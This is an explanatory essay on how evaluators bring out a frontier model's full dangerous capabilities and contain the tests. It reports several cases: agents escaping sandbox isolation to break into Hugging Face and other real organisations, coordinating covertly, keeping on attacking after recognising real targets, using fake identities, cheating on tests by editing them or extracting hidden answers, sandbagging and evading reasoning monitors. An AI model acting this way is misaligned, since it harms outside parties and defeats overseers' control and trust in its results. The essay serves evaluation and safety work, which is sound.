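The case for testing the strongest plausible version is much better when the weights are open. Barnett and Thiergart note that attackers who have the weights are on essentially the same footing as evaluators. These attackers can remove refusals, fine-tune on specialist material and keep trying for years, and the developer has no records to inspect. A new test two years after release might show that better scaffolds had made the model dangerous, but the developer couldn't recall the copies. Evaluators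 therefore need to fine-tune the model before release and leave a safety margin for methods that don't exist yet.

Low marginal risk can still be a reason to release such a model. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, holding back another one protects people very little. But evaluators can't tell whether two models are equally capable unless they put similar effort into both, and OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models it compared with gpt-oss.

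A developer may use a stronger version of the model internally than the one it releases. It may have trained the public product to refuse certain requests, limited the computing power it can use, or kept its best specialist version for its own researchers. Testing the public product doesn't measure what those researchers and their AI agents can already do. Evaluators should test the internal version with the permissions it has in everyday use. They may have little to restore, because the developer hasn't removed that version's tools and scaffolding.

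Internal agents may also be able to reach more than those permissions allow. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated from the internet during a cyber evaluation found a way onto it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Developers can also be slow to notice what their models are doing, even on computers they own. CSIS cites a timeline in which, some weeks earlier, OpenAI discovered unauthorised coordination among its agents only after it caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but the agents rebuilt their communication channel within days.

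METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and earlier in development where possible. Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* calls for evaluations and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) before a company deploys a model internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine internal deployment and information security as well as individual systems.

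Someone who steals the weights of a hosted chat model can do anything with them that people can do with an open model's weights, and the developer may not learn of the theft for some time. A company that wants to test only its product therefore has to show that likely attackers cannot steal the weights. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought that leading AI companies were far from being able to show that a determined state could not steal them.

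## How do evaluators restore what is missing, and when can they stop?

Once evaluators have decided which attackers to plan for, they have to build the version of the model that those attackers could use. They can't be certain they have found the best prompt or scaffold, so they need a method for improving the model's performance and a rule for when to stop. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines and its overall evaluation protocol offer a method that doesn't require evaluators to do all the elicitation in advance. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, still refers readers of its best-practice document to METR's protocol for advice on testing agents.

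### From practice tasks to a signed declaration

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators begin by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. They give it the best scaffold they have, which includes at least a command line, a way to reason in writing before acting, and a way to handle tasks too long to process at once. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, evaluators use the one that scores highest.

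They then run the model on a development set, a group of practice tasks. They look for the most important causes of failure, fix what they can by changing the scaffold or training the model further, and run the tasks again. This stage ends when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.

The score that counts comes from a separate test set that the evaluators haven't used for any of this work. Someone reads the transcript (the full record) of every run that scored below the maximum and writes down why the model failed. An outsider can then check the transcripts to see whether the evaluators had a good reason for each failure they did not fix.

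METR also lists warning signs. The success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. If the model fails easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor, and if it solves a very hard one, it may have made a lucky guess. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task could mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that the agent sometimes crashes. A drop in the total score after evaluators exclude or repeat some runs is also suspicious, because they should use that freedom only to correct underestimates. To check the whole procedure, they can apply it to a model whose abilities they already know, or to a password-locked model, whose lock shouldn't affect the final score.

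Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. They don't have to claim that no such improvement exists. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. It suggests testing the declaration later by asking another team to try to improve the score, and by comparing the predicted performance with the performance people eventually get from the model.

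METR described all of this as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that different types of failure respond to elicitation as it expected.

### Three kinds of failure

METR treats failures differently depending on how easily more elicitation could fix them. A **spurious** failure has an easy fix that works on nearly every kind of task. A **real** failure has no obvious fix, so it may reflect a limit on the model's ability. A **tradeoff** has an easy fix for one kind of task, but that fix may make the model worse at others.

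| Kind | Examples | What evaluators do about it on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model waits for approval that nobody will give, or claims that it can't use the internet when it can | Fix the problem and rerun the task, repair the run and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or forgets its goal | Leave the failure in the score, after trying to fix such problems on the practice tasks |
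| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or look for a general fix on the practice tasks and leave the failures that remain |

Telling the model in the last example to check less would help it finish but would probably cause more mistakes on tasks where one error ruins the result. METR also suggests that evaluators can recognise spurious failures caused by a model's habits because these failures recur in the same direction and an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct them.

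METR tested these categories in August 2024 on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, using 77 tasks. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs, so about half the failures seemed fixable without task-specific changes.

METR tested whether fixing a mistake would lead to success, using ten failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. It rewound each run to that point, had the model propose several next actions, and continued with the first one that avoided the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. The sample is tiny, and METR chose a mistake that looked easy to fix, but the result shows that a model can make a spurious mistake on a task it would have failed anyway.

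### An invented case: 40 tasks and a 50% threshold

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model can solve at least 50% of 40 tasks. The model solves 10. The evaluators read the transcripts of the other 30 and find 12 spurious failures and 18 real ones. They fix the problems that caused the 12 spurious failures and rerun those tasks, and the model solves 8 of them.

| Treatment of the 12 spurious failures | Tasks solved | Score | Compared with the threshold |
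|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 10 of 40 | 25% | Below |
| Fix and rerun them | 18 of 40 | 45% | Below |
| Count them all as successes | 22 of 40 | 55% | Above |

METR's guidelines permit evaluators either to rerun spurious failures or to count them all as successes, so two teams could follow the guidelines and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Rerunning gives better evidence because it shows whether the model can do the rest of the task. Counting every spurious failure as a success is quicker and more cautious. In this case, 10 of the 12 reruns would have to succeed for the model to reach the threshold. At the rate METR saw with GPT-4o, about 5 would succeed, giving the model a score of 37.5%.

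The labels matter as much as the reruns. If the evaluators move three failures from "spurious" to "real", the highest possible score falls from 55% to 47.5%, and the model passes under every treatment. A developer eager to release its model has a reason to look for three failures to relabel, so it is important for an outsider to read the transcripts.

Even the 45% score is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of the relevant kind of work, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 60%. In the companion protocol, METR says a developer who needs to be 95% confident should keep repeating the tasks until the whole interval lies below the threshold, or treat the model as having crossed it. The developer must also correct for checking the result after every round, since each check is another chance to pass by luck. Repeating the same 40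 tasks reduces the luck in individual runs, but evaluators still can't tell from those tasks how the model would do on ones they never wrote.

### What METR and the UK institute do in practice

METR's later tests have a different format from the one in its guidelines. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks to estimate each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. By default, METR runs the models in its own scaffolds, either the simple ReAct loop or Triframe, which makes an extra model call for advice before every action.

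The amount of elicitation varies. When METR evaluated six DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025, it spent roughly one workday on each. METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on the model's written reasoning and partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and other matters. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version of the model, access to its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. This help can save an outside evaluator days of work, but it also makes the verdict depend partly on the developer's own account of how well it elicited the model.

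The UK's AISI has a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline, plan their analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against test material leaking into the data they use to improve the model. They report both failed and successful attempts in a common format so that colleagues don't repeat them.

The rest of the checklist covers what AISI calls craftsmanship. Researchers should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might improve its performance. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms that will change as its staff gain experience. That seems sensible, since researchers can't use a checklist to determine when they have run out of good prompts to try.

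Reading transcripts has also become a much bigger job. METR ran each DeepSeek and Qwen model 8 times on 131 tasks, producing 1,048 transcripts per model. UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) mentions thousands of transcripts from the institute's own tests. A small team can't read all of these closely, so evaluators increasingly use software to pick out the ones worth reading.

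### Letting people help the model

Evaluators can also avoid spurious failures by running very few tests and letting a person step in. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, May 2026) argues for long, realistic tasks in which people may remove obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), a refusal or a crashed program. Nobody could do this across hundreds of tasks, but evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance. One well-supported attempt may be enough to show what a model can do at its best.

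In the first trial, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, filled in Apple's forms and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four interventions dealt with Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of where to find its login details. An automatic test might have counted any of the five as a failure. The whole run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

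This trial did not test dangerous tasks, but the same reasoning applies to them. A criminal who uses an agent to break into a company will solve a CAPTCHA for it, so a test that ends at the CAPTCHA underestimates the threat. If the threat model is an AI system that acts with no human help, the CAPTCHA may be a real obstacle, and evaluators should leave it in place.

Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to record when, why and how people intervene, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of the work the agent did. They admit that even blaming the crash on the scaffold was a judgement call. They had also told the agent that it was in an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help, partly so that it would ask for help when appropriate. This may have had the opposite effect in one case, when the agent made up a phone number that Apple's form required.

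Evaluators can learn little from a single run about how reliably an agent can do something, and they can't use it to rank agents. If the agent had failed to publish the app, Kapoor and colleagues would have learned very little, so tests like this are mainly useful as an early warning.

### Four rules for stopping

Many evaluators stop when the score levels off, but the HealthBench results showed that other kinds of effort may still help. METR judged from token-budget curves that five of the six DeepSeek and Qwen models it tested wouldn't gain much from more tokens, but it accepted that a different scaffold might bring out much more capability. A curve can also flatten because the team has run out of ideas. In the GPT-4o test, the five most common types of mistake accounted for 74% of failures, so a team that addressed only those would leave about a quarter of the failures unexamined. Consistent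 sandbagging would also produce a flat curve, and METR says its test of the DeepSeek and Qwen models was not robust to sandbagging.

A fixed amount of effort, such as one day per model, is easy to plan and makes models easier to compare. But a day's work on a familiar type of model may achieve much more than a day's work on a new one. METR ran into this problem when it had about ten days to test o1-preview and o1-mini, early OpenAI models that reasoned at length before answering. It found that they did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated. But it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities, because a little work on the scaffold had improved performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

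METR's *Evaluation reports* dates this result to September 12, 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. Later scaffolds, such as AIDE, substantially improved the model's coding. METR stopped because its access ended, although its results suggested that further work would help. It disclosed this, but a reader who saw only the comparison with the best public model could easily have felt too reassured. The case also shows why evaluators should be careful with categories such as "potentially fixable". A METR researcher later said that, in experiments with earlier models, only about half the problems METR called spurious could be fixed with little effort.

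Evaluators can instead stop once they have spent as much as the attacker could. This is the most relevant rule if they know who the attacker is, but they have to guess the attacker's budget, and the guess can go out of date. If computing prices halve, the same attacker can afford twice as many tokens. METR's protocol budgets at least twice the cost of human labour for computing on each task. That makes sense for judging whether an AI system could replace a paid worker, but an attacker might pay far more than a programmer's wages for a way into a power grid. An attacker can also download scaffolds that other people have spent years improving, so even one with a small budget may elicit strong performance.

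The fourth rule is to stop when a second team can't improve the score. METR's protocol uses a version of this rule, in which the test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" do better. If the second team improves the score, the first clearly stopped too early. If it doesn't, the strength of the evidence depends on how differently the two teams worked. Suppose a useful improvement exists and each team has a 60% chance of finding it. If they search independently, the chance that both miss it is only 16%. If the second team uses the first team's scaffold and follows its notes, that chance could be close to 40%, which is the chance that one team alone would miss it.

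Outside critics can do some of the second team's work. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complained that METR underestimated models by not running them in Claude Code or Codex. Someone from METR pointed out in reply that it had tested both, and METR's comparison had found no reliable advantage for either. The same person conceded another criticism, that METR had too few long tasks. For models that can already do most of the tasks, harder tasks may now be more useful than better scaffolds.

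Evaluators can combine these rules so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. They can treat the attacker's likely budget as a minimum, continue while the score is still rising, and then bring in a second team that uses different methods. If their access to the model ends before then, they should report the score as a lower bound and say which improvements they didn't have time to try.

### When the score is too high

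Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If evaluators fit their prompts and scaffold too closely to the development set, they may include tricks that work only on those tasks. The model will then score much higher on the development set than on the test set. METR suggests running a version that is less closely fitted to the development set. If that version does better on the test set, the extra fitting has lowered the model's test score.

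A model may also have memorised the answers. METR wants specific evidence of this before evaluators exclude a task, because a developer could otherwise dismiss any unwelcome success as memorisation. A long word-for-word quotation from a published solution would count, as would a perfect program written in one go on a task that normally takes several rounds of debugging. An unusually high score alone would not be enough.

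Sometimes the scoring is too generous. METR then allows evaluators to change and rerun a task only if they find a clear bug, or if a new test with people shows that the task is much easier than they had thought. These conditions are stricter than those for failures, again because a developer would benefit from explaining successes away. Even a working automatic grader can pass poor work. In March 2026 METR reported that the people who maintain the software in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass its automatic checks.

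Cheating is harder to deal with. In its test of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR used another AI model to look for cheating, and people checked the runs it rated most suspicious. DeepSeek-R1-0528 tried to cheat 15 times, usually by writing the expected answers into its program or changing the tests. None of the models' cheating attempts earned full marks. METR scored the cheating runs as zero, but there were too few to have affected the results much.

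With GPT-5.6 Sol it mattered a great deal. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
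|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting the cheating as success gives it credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. If a regulator had set a 50-hour threshold, the model would have been below it by the first method and above it by the other two.

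METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, basing this on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It also judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

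METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have helped. Evaluators could also close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, which METR's guidelines would allow where a bug had made the task different from its specification. But they should keep the cheating runs, because a model that fails a programming task by breaking into a test's hidden files has shown some skill at hacking, which an evaluator of cyber capabilities would want to know about.

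## What harm can testing a restored model cause?

To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators give it a command line and a large token budget, switch off the filters that would stop an ordinary attacker, and tell it to break into something. If the agent can reach a real computer, the test can turn into a real attack. When models were weaker, AISI judged this risk small enough to let its agents use the open internet, and it later admitted that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents being tested had acted against real organisations.

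### Three evaluations in July 2026

OpenAI published a technical report on its case in August. The other two accounts are Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*. The table shows how each organisation set up its tests. Classifiers are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

| Evaluation | Safeguards off | What the agents had | Internet access |
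|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | Classifiers, the product's standing instructions, automatic review of risky actions | Command line, Python, software installation, and in some runs far more reasoning tokens than customers get | Blocked, but agents broke through |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Classifiers and misuse monitoring; the models kept their safety training | A computer on a practice network | Open by mistake |
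| AISI's test | Classifiers | A virtual machine and a practice network | Open on purpose |

OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct route to the internet, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. The server had previously unknown flaws, and many agents shared one login for it. They used the server to leave one another messages and, from July 8, to get onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks, and they broke into its systems between July 11 and 13. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

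Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several warning signs. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and decided they didn't need to stop the run. Responders didn't discover that agents had taken administrator control of the package server until after the outage a week later. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI didn't connect the agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. It then shut down ExploitGym, removed the package server from the test environment and began putting high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network controls.

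After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs for similar cases and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

In one challenge, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop. In another challenge, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model compromised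 the third organisation and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic promised to expand its transcript monitoring and check its vendors' work more rigorously.

AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

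AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun three days earlier, but AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation live, so the alert came from general security monitoring. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were off too. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time, and it is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

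### Restoration, faulty set-ups and the models' own conduct

The missing safeguards probably made a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often its models tried to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the scaffold and standing instructions from its Codex product could cut the rate to less than 1% of what it was with the generic instructions used in research. Anthropic says its released safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. Both companies have an interest in showing that their products are safe, but filters designed to block hacking would likely have stopped some of it.

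OpenAI's result also suggests that evaluators had removed more safeguards than they needed to. They have to remove the classifiers, which would block the attack they want to measure, but they could still tell the agent to stay inside the test, as long as they check that this doesn't also make it give up on permitted attacks.

The longer OpenAI let its agents work, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. This makes elicitation harder to do safely, because evaluators also use long runs to find out what recent models can do.

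Other causes of these incidents had little to do with restoration. Anthropic's incidents could not have happened if the network had been closed as planned. In OpenAI's test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions similarly led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going out of bounds. But AISI's agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

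The models' own conduct also mattered. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are rough because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI traced part of its research model's behaviour to training that had rewarded the model for solving tasks by exploiting the systems around it.

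Evaluators had some warning of this. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI had reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated on cyber evaluations. AISI defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI published those figures on July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned actions in its own test. The prompt in that test named several systems as out of scope, as OpenAI points out, but AISI hadn't specifically told the agents not to deceive people or attack targets on the internet.

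Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That seems fair for the runs in which Claude believed its targets were simulated, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising that its target was a real company. Anthropic is also cautious about the better behaviour of its newest model, because six runs under different conditions are not a controlled comparison.

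### Containing the agent without spoiling the test

Evaluators could run the agent on a network with no outside connection. As OpenAI found, blocking the agent's direct internet access isn't enough if it can reach another machine that is online. Evaluators therefore have to remove such machines or copy everything the agent will need onto the sealed network beforehand. This makes the test less realistic, because a human attacker can look things up and download new tools during an attack.

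Stronger models may lose less from this. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI's tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much better defences than its earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target domain in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful models built or repaired their own tools, so they might have managed without many downloads.

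A simulated network can also make an attack too easy. AISI had to switch off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well with the virtual machines. A fault in the network's router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. As in AISI's earlier simulations, no human defenders were watching.

If the threat involves deceiving people or tampering with public software, evaluators can simulate part of the internet as well. AISI did this before GPT-6 Astra's release, when it tested the model with the cyber classifiers off for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that the intended victims rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack, outside the scope of its task, 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%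 of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive simulated developers, much as Mythos 5 had done with real developers in July.

The 29.2% depends on skill as well as willingness, because a weaker model might try the same attack and fail. But Astra also attempted unsanctioned activity more often than the older models. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. A more carefully written reply might have prevented some of the attacks, and evaluators could test that in the same simulation with little extra work.

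OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. This is consistent with AISI's result, because an ordinary office task gives a model little reason to attack anyone. Evaluators therefore can't use a model's good conduct in office work to judge how much containment a hacking test needs.

The main limitation of AISI's result is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently. Convincing simulations are hard to build. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) worked out the institute's name and identified a staff member, despite countermeasures. Anthropic's case shows the opposite danger, in which a model that expects a simulation attacks a real company. Evaluators should be certain that everything around an agent is simulated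 before telling it so.

Proxy tasks do less to prevent harm from testing in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that explains how to grow a harmless virus hasn't given anyone instructions for making a dangerous one. But the July cybersecurity evaluations already used practice tasks, and the agents caused harm by the way they tried to solve them.

Evaluators can also restore a model in stages. They might start on a sealed network with a small token budget, then raise the budget, and only then allow limited internet access. If the model crosses the capability threshold early on, they don't need to try the riskier configurations. If it acts outside its permitted scope, they can stop and report the score as a lower bound. But staging takes longer, and good behaviour in short runs may not last in long ones. Staging could also miss an ability that appears only when the model has all its tools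 at once.

Live monitoring reduces a test's realism the least because the agent keeps its tools. OpenAI estimates that its current system, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule addresses the failure on June 27, when the alarm worked but people let the run continue.

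Astra-class models can evade monitoring of their reasoning when told to. OpenAI has seen no evidence that they hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A long attack on a company network probably needs more reasoning than that, but evaluators would still be unwise to monitor only the model's reasoning when they can also watch the network traffic, which is how AISI caught its own incident.

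### Keeping a version that doesn't refuse

Helpful-only models create another risk, because someone could steal them or an insider could misuse them. None of the July incidents involved such theft or misuse. Anthropic's models in those incidents still had their safety training, and a helpful-only version in the same position might have been less likely to stop.

A helpful-only version is only somewhat more useful than the ordinary one to a thief who gets the weights, since fine-tuning can remove refusals fairly cheaply, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. Losing a version that evaluators have trained on specialist biology or hacking material would be much worse, because the thief might not be able to obtain that material. An employee or outside tester with only a login can't retrain the public model, but could get immediate answers to dangerous questions from a helpful-only one. If the usual monitoring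 is also off, this misuse may go unnoticed. Developers can limit the risk by giving few people access, recording every use and requiring a second person's approval for the most dangerous work, none of which should affect the test results.

Developers also need to know where all the copies are. OpenAI reported that it had shut down its research model's whole family by July 23, then found another little-used version on July 29. It moved the family's weights into restricted storage and deleted the copies elsewhere. Developers could store helpful-only versions in the same way. Deleting them after each evaluation would be safer, but the developer would have to train a new one whenever better scaffolds required another test.

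Protecting the weights includes containing the agents. In a separate run on July 19, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI kept passwords and keys for its internal systems. If an evaluator stores dangerous versions of a model on the same infrastructure as its tests, an escaped agent could find a way to reach those versions.

### The pauses that followed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began its review. AISI stopped all related evaluations and withdrew its staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI kept ExploitGym disabled and did not let even lower-risk cyber tests restart automatically. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported another incident on July 29, during a capture-the-flag evaluation of OpenAI technology involving Irregular. Two days earlier, Anthropic had notified Irregular of its own three incidents. OpenAI said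 it would review how outside evaluators test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run.

Pausing evaluations prevents further testing accidents, but the developer then learns less about its newest models. If staff and internal agents keep using an untested model, much of the danger remains and nobody is measuring it. OpenAI avoided this problem with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack by stopping all training and use of it on July 25.

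## When does a low score justify calling a model safe?

A score below the threshold doesn't by itself show that a model is safe, even if the model's tools and scaffolding were restored and it completed the tests without incident. The developer also needs an inability argument, an explanation of why a model that failed these tasks couldn't help a real attacker cause serious harm, even without safeguards.

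Goemans and colleagues wrote their cyber template as a safety case, in which the developer breaks each broad claim into narrower ones until it can check them against evidence. The developer also lists the known ways a claim could fail, called **defeaters**. The table condenses the template into four claims, the last of which is implicit in the template's plans for monitoring and revision.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could make it false |
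|---|---|---|
| The proxy tasks cover the threat | Expert judgement, and experiments on how people of different skill levels do on the tasks | An attack that needs none of the tested skills, or one that governments keep secret |
| Elicitation was at least as good as the attacker's | Transcripts, fine-tuning results and independent review | An attacker with better data, or with a tool the evaluators left out |
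| The score is far enough below the threshold | Enough attempts, and reliable human scores for comparison | Too few attempts, or a fault that affects all of them |
| Nothing important will change before the next test | Monitoring, and a date for the next test | Better scaffolds, cheaper computing, new tools or stolen weights |

The argument needs all four claims, so it can be weak overall even if a developer is confident in each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends expressing confidence in a cyber inability argument as a probability. If a developer is 90% sure of each claim, and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only about 66% sure that all four are true. The remaining 34% is not the chance of disaster, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong.

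### Do the tasks cover the threat?

The cyber template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers can't test for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks they rely on monitoring after release, a written procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could come before the developer reacts, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The emergency plan doesn't work for models with open weights, because the developer can't take other people's copies offline.

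Testing skills separately can also make a model look safer than it is. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn what it is missing from text in its prompt. Given a good manual, it could then complete the whole task.

Some developers test for a supposed prerequisite of a dangerous act instead of the act itself. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an indirect inability argument. Google DeepMind used one to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The company claimed that such harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (a model's understanding of what it is and where it is running), and argued from proxy tasks that Gemini lacked at least one.

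Six outside reviewers examined this case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Nobody had hidden anything in either incident. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a model could fail every stealth test and cause great damage through ordinary access to an important system.

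The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "AI model" in the safety case meant only the language model or also included scaffolds, long-term memory and tools. This gap is serious because a reader can't tell whether the claim would still apply after someone connected a new tool.

### What 60 failures can show

Imagine that a model attacks a practice network 60 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

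(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the rule of three puts the approximate 95% upper bound on its true success rate at 3 divided by 60, or 5%. The true rate may well be much lower, but the test can't rule out 4.9%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.049)^50, or about 92%, of succeeding at least once.

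| Failures with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

To be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of success is below 5%, evaluators need about 58 failed test attempts for every attempt the attacker can make. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same statistics to public sets of harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests. The largest set reviewed has 2,100 requests, still too few to catch such a model 95% of the time.

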